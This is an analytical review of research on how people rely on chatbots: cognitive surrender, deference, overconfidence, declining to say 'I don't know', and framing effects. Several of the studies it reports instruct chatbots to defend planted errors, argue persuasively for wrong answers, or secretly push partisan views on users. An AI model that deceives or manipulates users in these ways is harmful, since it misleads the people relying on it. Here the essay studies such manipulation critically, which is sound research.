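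Shaw and Nave interpret their results as cognitive surrender. Psychologists commonly divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave's theory of surrender adds System 3, the reasoning people obtain from an AI. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but keeps judging the result, as when using a calculator.

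The three studies and a small additional online sample had 1,372 participants in all. When participants opened the chat and received a faulty answer, they gave that answer on 73.2% of questions, which counted as surrender. On 19.7%, they rejected it and got the question right, which counted as offloading. On the other 7.1%, they rejected it but were still wrong.

Surrender is supposed to mean accepting the chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny, but the experiments classify people only by the answer they give. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and was convinced by it would count as having surrendered, and so would someone who had already reached the same wrong answer and opened the chat to confirm it. The experiments therefore show that people often end up with the chatbot's wrong answer, but they give much weaker evidence that people do so with minimal scrutiny.

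Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also criticise measures based only on outcomes. They gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors and three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. To see how people reached their answers, the researchers logged every click, scroll, copy and paste. They scored overreliance mainly by how many planted errors remained in the finished work.

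In the trip task, people who kept more errors tended to paste whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, without editing them, which looks a lot like surrender. People who kept fewer tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot and to revise what they pasted. In the ranking task, Liu and colleagues also found a small cluster of people who relied heavily on the chatbot but did scrutinise its answer. They hesitated and asked the chatbot about the answer, but it had been instructed to defend its errors with plausible reasons, and it persuaded them to adopt the answer.

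The logs can't show that pasting causes errors, since people in a hurry might paste more and check less. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned them that they might be paid less if they didn't take the experiment seriously, so some participants may have copied because they thought they were supposed to.

### The break-even point

Shaw and Nave set their chatbot to be wrong about half the time, which is far worse than a current chatbot would do on puzzles like these. Their results can still give an estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be before access to it helps. Let *p* be the share of questions on which it is right. In Study 1, users got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so their average accuracy is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*). They break even with people working alone when

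71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8,

which gives *p* = 14.3/39.5, or about 0.36. On these numbers, users gain on average if the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. At 50%, roughly the rate in the experiment, they would get about 51% right, five points better than people without a chatbot. The participants in the experiment that made cognitive surrender famous were, on average, better off for having the chatbot.

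The same calculation for Study 3 gives a different threshold for people with incentives and feedback.

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who do well alone need a more accurate chatbot to break even, because they have less to gain from its right answers and more to lose from its wrong ones. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says the goal is an AI that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. With such an AI, the break-even point would be zero, but none of the three groups came close to that.

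The main assumption is that people behave the same way however accurate the chatbot is, which is probably false. Someone who rarely catches a chatbot in an error is likely to open it more often and question it less, which would make them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. In the extreme case, a user copies every answer, so their accuracy equals the chatbot's, *p*. People working alone in Study 1 were right 45.8% of the time, so copying everything would give better results on these puzzles if *p* were higher than that.

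If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, someone who always copies its answer would get 95% of the puzzles right. People who behaved as in Study 1 would get only 69%, mostly because they would often not open the chat. As chatbots become more accurate, people can miss more right answers by relying on them too little than by relying on them too much.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that losing a right answer because of a faulty chatbot does ten times as much harm as gaining one from a correct chatbot does good. The loss of 14.3 points then counts ten times as much as the gain of 25.2, and the chatbot must be right about 85% of the time for the benefit to outweigh the harm. If the harm is a hundred times as great, the threshold is about 98%. The original 36% seems reasonable for a puzzle, but it is much too low for a question about what to eat instead of salt.

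Several other assumptions matter less but could move the result in either direction. One is that the alternative to the chatbot is thinking alone, whereas most people could also search the web or ask someone. Another is that the time a chatbot saves has no value. A third is that the chatbot's errors are always the ones that intuition suggests, which may be unusually hard to catch. The fourth is that people have to give an answer, when in real life they could say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people become less willing to say this after getting AI advice.

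### The case for deferring

All this supports an objection to the alarm about cognitive surrender, which is that following a source that is usually right is sensible, even if it is occasionally wrong. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where the system is statistically superior. Someone who trusts a reliable forecast of dry weather, leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet has been unlucky but hasn't reasoned badly. Researchers define following a chatbot's wrong answer as overreliance, but the person may still have been right to trust the chatbot.

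Philosophers have a stronger version of the objection. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes preemptionism, a view that Linda Zagzebski and others developed for human authorities. It holds that when a source reliably outperforms a person, the person should replace their own reasons with the source's verdict, not just add the verdict to them. The argument is that when the source has a better track record, any compromise between its verdict and the person's own judgement risks being less accurate than the verdict alone.

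Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of two-option questions, a user is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 42, with the chatbot right on 36 of these and the user on six. A user who always overrules the chatbot will be wrong in 86% of these disagreements. Overruling it makes sense only when the user has some special reason to think that particular answer is wrong.

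Lange rejects preemptionism because users may know something the system didn't consider, and they can't notice this if they have stopped weighing reasons. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI than with human experts, partly because AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt. This seems overstated, since many chatbots do hedge. Lange instead proposes that users treat the AI's answer as strong evidence and combine it with their own. On this view, users should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably missed.

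Under both positions, people should usually defer to a much better source. The positions differ on whether people can tell when not to. If they can't, Lange's advice to keep weighing one's own reasons could make them less accurate than if they simply copied the source.

### Can people tell good answers from bad?

Shaw and Nave's participants could tell correct chatbot answers from faulty ones to a small extent. In Study 1 they followed 92.7% of the correct answers they looked up and 79.8% of the faulty ones, a difference of 13 points. In Study 3 the difference was about 8 points in the control group and 35 points with incentives and feedback.

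*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by varying the chatbot's track record. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half of them right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was really GPT-4.5 instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The researchers chose a fifth question that the student felt unsure about. On that one, the adviser always argued against the student's original answer and was right half the time.

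In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% adopted the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four earlier questions. In the second experiment, the students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made almost no difference. The corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

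In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made it harder for the adviser to change students' minds on the last question, which was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up their right answer when the adviser had a perfect record, compared with 21% when the adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

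The best reply to the objection that deference is rational is that students who got no feedback kept deferring to a source with a bad record. Deferring to a source because of its record makes sense only if one would stop when the record is bad. Shaw and Nave couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment, but Jones and colleagues varied feedback alone, so feedback evidently matters by itself. Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes months late or not at all.

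Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but it also seems to have made them more likely to accept the good adviser's single error, which persuaded 67% of students with feedback and 38% without. This is to be expected when people defer to good sources, and it would be odd to call it irrational, even though a trusted source can do more harm on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

The students had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the first two experiments combined, students who disagreed with the adviser on the first question, before it had a track record, adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident on these questions. On the final questions, where they felt unsure, they were no more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one. People seem to tell good advice from bad mainly where they need advice least,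 on subjects they already know something about.

Argument also had its own effect. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line statement of the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. If students had been deferring only to the source's record, the bare statement should have persuaded about as many of them.

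These experiments probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary chatbots. An ordinary chatbot isn't usually trying to convince its user of something false, and nobody would expect one to be wrong four times out of four. Real users also know something about a chatbot's reputation, so they have some basis for trust even without feedback on each answer. But a chatbot that is reliable on one kind of question may not be reliable on another, and Jones and colleagues give little reason to think users would notice when it isn't.

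### People and AI together

If people could reliably tell good answers from bad, a person with an AI should outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly from before people commonly used chatbots. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

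The combination of people and AI beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI to begin with, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at identifying birds and judging hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, so the bird-spotters corrected its errors and used it to correct their own. People judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, and would have done better to accept every AI verdict. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that Jones's students recognised good advice mainly where they felt they knew the answer.

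The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though there were too few of these results to rule out chance.

In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update restricted to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters measured how the AI did without a person. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers' own checks covered just 30 papers at each stage.

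Both analyses set a demanding standard by comparing the combination with the better performer. Researchers who pick the better performer after seeing the scores sometimes pick one that was just lucky, which makes the combination look a little worse than it is. The comparison also assumes that someone knows in advance which performer is better. People deciding whether to copy a chatbot's answer about an unfamiliar subject often don't know this and may have no good way to find out.

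## Does a chatbot's answer make people too sure of themselves?

Someone with a question has to decide which answer seems best, and also whether they know enough to answer at all. Shaw and Nave measured only the first decision. The second matters most when a mistake could do serious harm, because a person can suspend judgement by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". The man who replaced his salt with bromide would have been better off concluding that he didn't know what was safe.

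Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe how people make this second decision. A person thinks of a best answer, estimates the probability *p* that it is right (monitoring), and gives the answer only if *p* reaches some threshold (control). The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a right answer gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and silence costs nothing, then answering pays on average when

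*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, which means *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

The threshold is 0.5 when the gain from a right answer equals the loss from a wrong one, and about 0.91 when the loss is ten times the gain. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for scoring language models uses the same arithmetic.

To see whether people behave like this, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence. They then took the test again for money and could skip questions. The estimated confidence threshold for giving an answer averaged 0.61 when gains and losses were equal and 0.84 when a wrong answer lost ten times what a right one earned. Skipping also made their answers more accurate. Students who had to produce answers from memory got 47% right when they couldn't skip, but 76% of the answers they chose to give under equal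 payoffs were right.

Skipping questions helps only if people feel less sure of their wrong answers. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith included deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On these questions the students' confidence averaged 32%, but they were right only 12% of the time, and their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They still used about the same confidence threshold for answering as on ordinary questions (0.63 against 0.68). A fluent wrong answer from a chatbot might mislead people in the same way.

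### Five experiments with film questions

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether access to a chatbot changes how often people suspend judgement. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got almost all of these questions wrong.

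In Study 1a, people without AI suspended judgement on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed one of three stored answers instead. The figures were then 44% and 3%.

Study 2 added payments and a confidence rating. Half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgement. People suspended judgement less often in this study even without AI, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. Study 3 therefore dropped the rating. It also reminded people of the payments before every question. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like the summaries above search results.

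| Study | Money at stake | Suspended judgement, without AI | Suspended judgement, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4, advice affected people even when they hadn't sought it. Without money at stake, unrequested answers made people less likely to suspend judgement, by at least as much as requested answers had.

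In Study 2, average confidence without money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. Unaided people were right 28% of the time, so their confidence was about as high as it should have been. People with AI were right 10% of the time. The rating was not strictly a probability, but a gap of 66 points is too large to blame on the scale. (Shaw and Nave also found that people became more confident when they could consult a chatbot that was often wrong.)

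News coverage combined some of these results from separate studies. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports the fall from 44% to 3% alongside the rise in confidence, but the fall comes from Study 1b and the rise from Study 2. In Study 2, suspended judgement fell from 17% to 1%.

### Higher confidence or a lower threshold?

When people suspend judgement less often with AI, the simpler explanation is probably that they believe it, much as Koriat and Goldsmith's students believed the answer "Sydney". In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, people will answer more often if their confidence rises and their threshold for answering stays the same, and confidence rose enormously in Marcoccia and colleagues' study. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that people lower their threshold when AI has supplied a fluent answer, so that they respond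 even when they are less sure. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare how sure people were when they answered and when they declined, with and without AI, but they report only average confidence.

If AI lowered how sure people need to be before settling on an answer, reminding them that mistakes have serious consequences could raise that threshold again. But people who are confident in a wrong answer will think the reminder doesn't apply to them.

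Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people suspend judgement more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies that tested this found a significant interaction. Among people with AI, money raised the rate of suspended judgement by about six percentage points in both Study 3 and Study 4. Among people without AI, it raised the rate by nine points in Study 3 and five in Study 4. People with AI evidently still cared about the cost of a mistake. But in both studies, their rate of suspended judgement was over 30 points lower than that of people without AI, whether or not money was at stake.

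Although the prediction failed, AI could still have cancelled most of the effect of money without the researchers being able to tell. That effect was only four to nine points among people without AI, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups was about seven or eight points.

The threshold formula may explain why the payments had so little effect. When gains and losses are equal, a person should answer whenever they are more than 50% confident. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5%, so by their own estimate they were usually right to answer. If a wrong answer had cost a dollar instead of ten cents, the threshold would have been 91%, and a person with that average confidence should have declined. None of the five experiments tried this, so it is unclear whether large penalties would restore people's willingness to say "I don't know".

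The payments improved accuracy among people with AI by five to seven points. In Studies 2 and 3, people asked for advice less often when money was at stake (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in Study 3). In Study 4 they couldn't avoid the advice, so they must have rejected it more often. The researchers did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement could have come from web searches.

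Even with these payments, people answered too often. In Study 2, someone who wrote "I don't know" for all six questions would have lost nothing. The average person without AI would have lost about seven cents, and the average person with AI about 38 cents.

### Was it unreasonable to answer?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, participants who suspended judgement less often can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was bad. Nobody told them which model they were using, and someone familiar with good chatbots had some reason to expect good answers. When the researchers put the same six questions to newer models in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered five acceptably, so a person who copied either of them would have been right to stop saying "I don't know".

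The experiments therefore show that misplaced trust does harm, but they are weaker evidence that the trust was unreasonable. To judge that, it would help to know whether people become more cautious when a chatbot is less reliable. The students in Jones and colleagues' study became more cautious only when somebody told them the correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually right. A chatbot that declined to answer when it was unsure might also produce different results.

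The scoring probably exaggerates the harm to accuracy. The researchers accepted fairly vague answers, such as "a car" for the vehicle one character drives, and green, brown or blue for the colour of a turtle. Koriat and Goldsmith note that people can protect their accuracy by answering in more general terms. Someone who guessed "a car" was right, while someone who copied "a 2007 Fiat 500" from the AI was wrong. Giving a wrong detail instead of a vague but correct answer is a real harm, but a smaller one than no longer knowing what the car was.

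The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as suspended judgement. The basic payment was 30 pence and nobody needed to know the answers, so some people without AI may have just skipped questions. People with AI could easily fill the box by copying its answer. Two of the AI's 18 stored answers matched the accepted ones, so copying them all would have given a score of about 11%. People with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, which suggests that many of them mostly copied. People might be more careful with a medical question, but a study of film trivia can't show whether they would be.

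### Can people judge how well they did?

People can assess themselves by judging how confident they are in a single answer or by estimating how well they did overall. The overall estimate could affect whether they use a chatbot again and how closely they check its answers.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT was on the screen beside the problems, and participants had to consult it at least once on each. On average, they got 12.98 right but thought they had got 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people working without AI had averaged 9.45, so the chatbot seems to have helped a good deal, though less than its users believed.

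Much of this error may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. Participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74 problems, but it averaged 13.65. They overestimated it by about four points and themselves by about three and a half. If they mostly adopted its answers, overrating ChatGPT would be enough to make them overrate their own scores. Working through the problems did not correct the mistake. They had predicted a score of 15.96 before starting, and their estimate was higher afterward.

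The second study complicates the idea that AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues promised participants extra pay for assessing themselves accurately and recruited a new comparison group that did not use AI.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People with and without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. They were also about equally poor at telling which of their answers were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, people were more confident in the right answer about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it. Someone with no insight would be more confident in the right answer 50% of the time. By these measures, ChatGPT made people more accurate without making them worse at judging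 their own performance.

The AI users made fewer mistakes than people without AI, but they were unaware of a larger share of them. They made 6.7 mistakes on average and thought they had made 2.9, or 43% of the true number. People without AI made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4, or 62%. The share of unnoticed mistakes may be the more useful number for someone deciding how much checking an answer needs.

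The results also bear on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release about the research, quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that this effect "vanishes" with AI. In the raw scores it only shrank, since the lowest-scoring quarter of AI users still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter did. The stronger claim depends on a statistical model. In that model, a person of skill θ gets a proportion Φ(θ) of the problems right and estimates the proportion as

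Φ((θ + *b*)/σ),

where *b* is a bias shared by the whole group, σ measures how poorly people perceive their own skill, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. When σ is above 1, estimates vary less with skill than scores do, which produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Fernandes and colleagues estimated σ at 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and could not distinguish the second figure from 1. The model therefore attributes the AI users' error to a general optimism that strong and weak performers shared.

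Welsch also says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only about 0.2 in each study. That accounts for roughly 4% of the variation between people. AI literacy was also self-reported, so people who tend to overrate themselves may have overrated both their knowledge and their scores. These results suggest that technical knowledge alone won't make people good judges of AI's answers, but they are a poor reason to avoid teaching people about AI.

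People can misjudge both how much they use AI and how well they do with it. On average, participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) expected to use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, which included sums such as 27 + 56, they expected 20%, but the actual rate was 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. This fits the idea that people consult a chatbot partly out of habit, without checking whether they already know the answer.

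The mistake may matter more for students, who need to know what they can do without help. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment in which students did 48% better at mathematics with ChatGPT but 17% worse than a comparison group in a later exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), students who had practised with unrestricted access to a chatbot did not recognise this decline. Their practice scores were a misleading guide to their own ability because they measured what the student and the chatbot could do together.

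Overconfidence doesn't always lead to overreliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment reported in *Knowing About Knowing*, in which people who overrated their own ability relied on an AI too little. Someone who overrates a chatbot will tend to accept its mistakes, while someone who overrates their own judgement may reject its good advice. Researchers cannot distinguish these two errors with a single question about how confident people feel.

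## Can framing change a judgement when the facts are right?

Questions about films have right answers, so Marcoccia and colleagues could count how often people got them wrong. Answers to many of the other questions people ask chatbots are harder to mark as right or wrong. An answer about whether to take a course or support a policy may contain no false statements and still push the reader towards one conclusion.

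Suppose 90 out of every 100 people who pay for an exam course pass the exam, and 85 out of every 100 who study alone also pass. Someone thinking of paying for the course consults a chatbot. Framing could influence this person in at least four ways.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Tone | The answer says that "an impressive 90%" pass, when it could have said that one in ten still fail |
| Selection and emphasis | The answer spends four paragraphs on the teachers and the pass rate, and one clause on people who study alone |
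| Suggested wording | The user starts an email to an employer with "I think the course", and the program offers "is the best way to make sure I pass" |
| Adoption of the user's framing | The user asks why the course is worth the money, and the chatbot lists reasons why it is |

If the answer never mentions people who study alone, every sentence in it is still true, but the reader will probably conclude that the course makes a big difference, when the gap is only five points. The framing has then become an error by omission, which is a kind of interpretive error. There is no sharp boundary between framing and error, but a workable test is whether someone who believed every sentence would end up wrong about what they asked.

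Researchers have measured the effects of framing on choices (what people would buy or fund), attitudes (how far they favour something) and beliefs (what they think is true). Someone can come to like a policy more without believing anything new about it, so evidence of one effect is not necessarily evidence of another.

### Tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested how often language models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. They gave six models long Amazon reviews of electronics and transcripts of news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

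The 26.5% figure in UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, is an average over reviews and interviews, though the release describes it as the share of reviews whose sentiment changed. The individual models' results average 22.4% for reviews and 30.5% for interviews. Some of these changes are probably labelling mistakes, because a wrong label on either text being compared can look like a change of tone. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against customers' star ratings on 500 reviews and found that they agreed 92% of the time.

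The researchers then tested whether such changes affect decisions. They chose extreme cases, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Seventy people read either the original reviews or the summaries, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

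People were about 62% more likely to say they would buy (84% against 52%). The paper and the press release both describe them as 32% more likely, but 32 is the gap in percentage points. The price they were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%, and all the choices were hypothetical. Each person also judged several products. The main statistical test treats those judgements as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, though a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

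The press release also wrongly applies the result to chatbot summaries in general. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, sorts the changes in sentiment by direction for four of the models. Only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 percentage points, the average effect over all summaries would be about 1.3 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral. For three of the models, changes that made a product sound better were about as common as changes that made it sound worse. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, made products sound worse more than twice as often as it made them sound better. These results give little reason to think that chatbot summaries increase sales overall.

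The experiment also probably did not measure a framing effect. People read a review mainly to learn whether the reviewer recommends the product, and a summary that turns a complaint into praise gets this wrong, even if every detail in it comes from the original. The 84% figure is better evidence that people act on a summary that misreports the reviewer's verdict. A test of tone alone would need two summaries that list the same merits and faults, one in warmer language than the other, and a check that readers of both draw the same conclusion about the reviewer's opinion.

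### Selection and emphasis

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came closer to holding the facts fixed. They asked 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told either to write as a historian and teacher or to adopt a given set of liberal or conservative opinions.

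The participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, an effect size read the same way as Hedges' *g*.

| Summary | Average score | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
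| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

A *d* of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. This overstates a difference of a tenth of a point, because both averages lie about halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". Daniel Karell, the senior author, calls the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

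The default summaries matter most for ordinary users, since nobody had asked the model to take a side, but the evidence about them is the weakest. Shu and colleagues found no clear effect of these summaries on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when they analysed each group separately. This could be because smaller groups give less precise estimates. However, their Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for there being no effect, moderately favoured no effect in each group. That is hard to reconcile with an effect on readers as a whole, so the finding needs to be replicated. The evidence for the deliberately liberal summaries is stronger, because they moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative summaries clearly moved only conservatives.

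The experiment compared whole texts, so it can't show whether readers responded to GPT-4o's choice of details, the space it gave them or its wording. It also covered only two events, although further tests suggested that GPT-4o's descriptions of similar events lean the same way.

### Chatbots that take a political side

Most people who use a chatbot choose their own questions. To allow for this, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) let 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk freely with GPT-3.5 in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Without telling the participants, they instructed the model to answer as a liberal for some people and as a conservative for others. A third group used a neutral version.

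In one task, people rated their opinion of two obscure topics on a seven-point scale before and after discussing them with the chatbot. Conservatives usually support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and liberals the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts the wildlife trade. The study compared people's attitudes with those of people who had used the neutral chatbot.

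On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a bigger move to the right among both Democrats and Republicans. On topics that conservatives usually support, it multiplied those odds by about 2.7 among Democrats and had no clear effect on Republicans, many of whom already agreed with it. The liberal chatbot moved members of both parties to the left on conservative topics, but on liberal topics it had no more effect than the neutral one.

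The researchers think this was because the *neutral* chatbot had already made both parties more favourable to the liberal topics. Someone who learns from a plain description that the Lacey Act restricts trade in illegally taken wildlife might reasonably decide that it is a good law, so a change of opinion after reading an answer is not enough to show framing. The difference between the chatbots' effects is better evidence, but the model wrote each reply afresh, so the three versions may have differed in facts as well as emphasis.

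In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They first allocated the money, then got the chatbot's comments, discussed them and decided. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for participants whose chatbot took the opposite side.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
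|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8% of the budget towards the other party's priorities, which is a fairly large change for a short conversation, although the choice was imaginary. Much of the change probably came from explicit advice, because 48% of participants asked the chatbot what it thought of the budget. In the opinion task, only about 6% asked for its view, and four out of five first messages asked what the topic was. The opinion task is better evidence about framing because the slant came in reply to a neutral question.

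People who noticed the bias changed their judgements about as much as people who did not. Those who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less. Neither comparison was randomised, so something other than knowledge of AI may explain the smaller change.

### Suggested wording

A program that completes sentences can put an opinion into a person's writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that this can change attitudes on a public issue. Its 1,506 American participants wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, while the rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggested words one at a time by pressing a key.

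Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model tended to follow the opinions of writers who argued strongly for the other side. The researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved attitudes the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). The comparison group had no assistant, but simply having one could not explain shifts in opposite directions.

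The posts changed more than the attitudes. Sentences in favour of social media were about twice as likely with the favourable assistant, and the same was true of critical sentences with the critical one. Convenience explains some of this, because the assistant influenced the fastest writers roughly twice as much as people who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Few noticed the slant, with 10% calling the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them and 30% when it disagreed.

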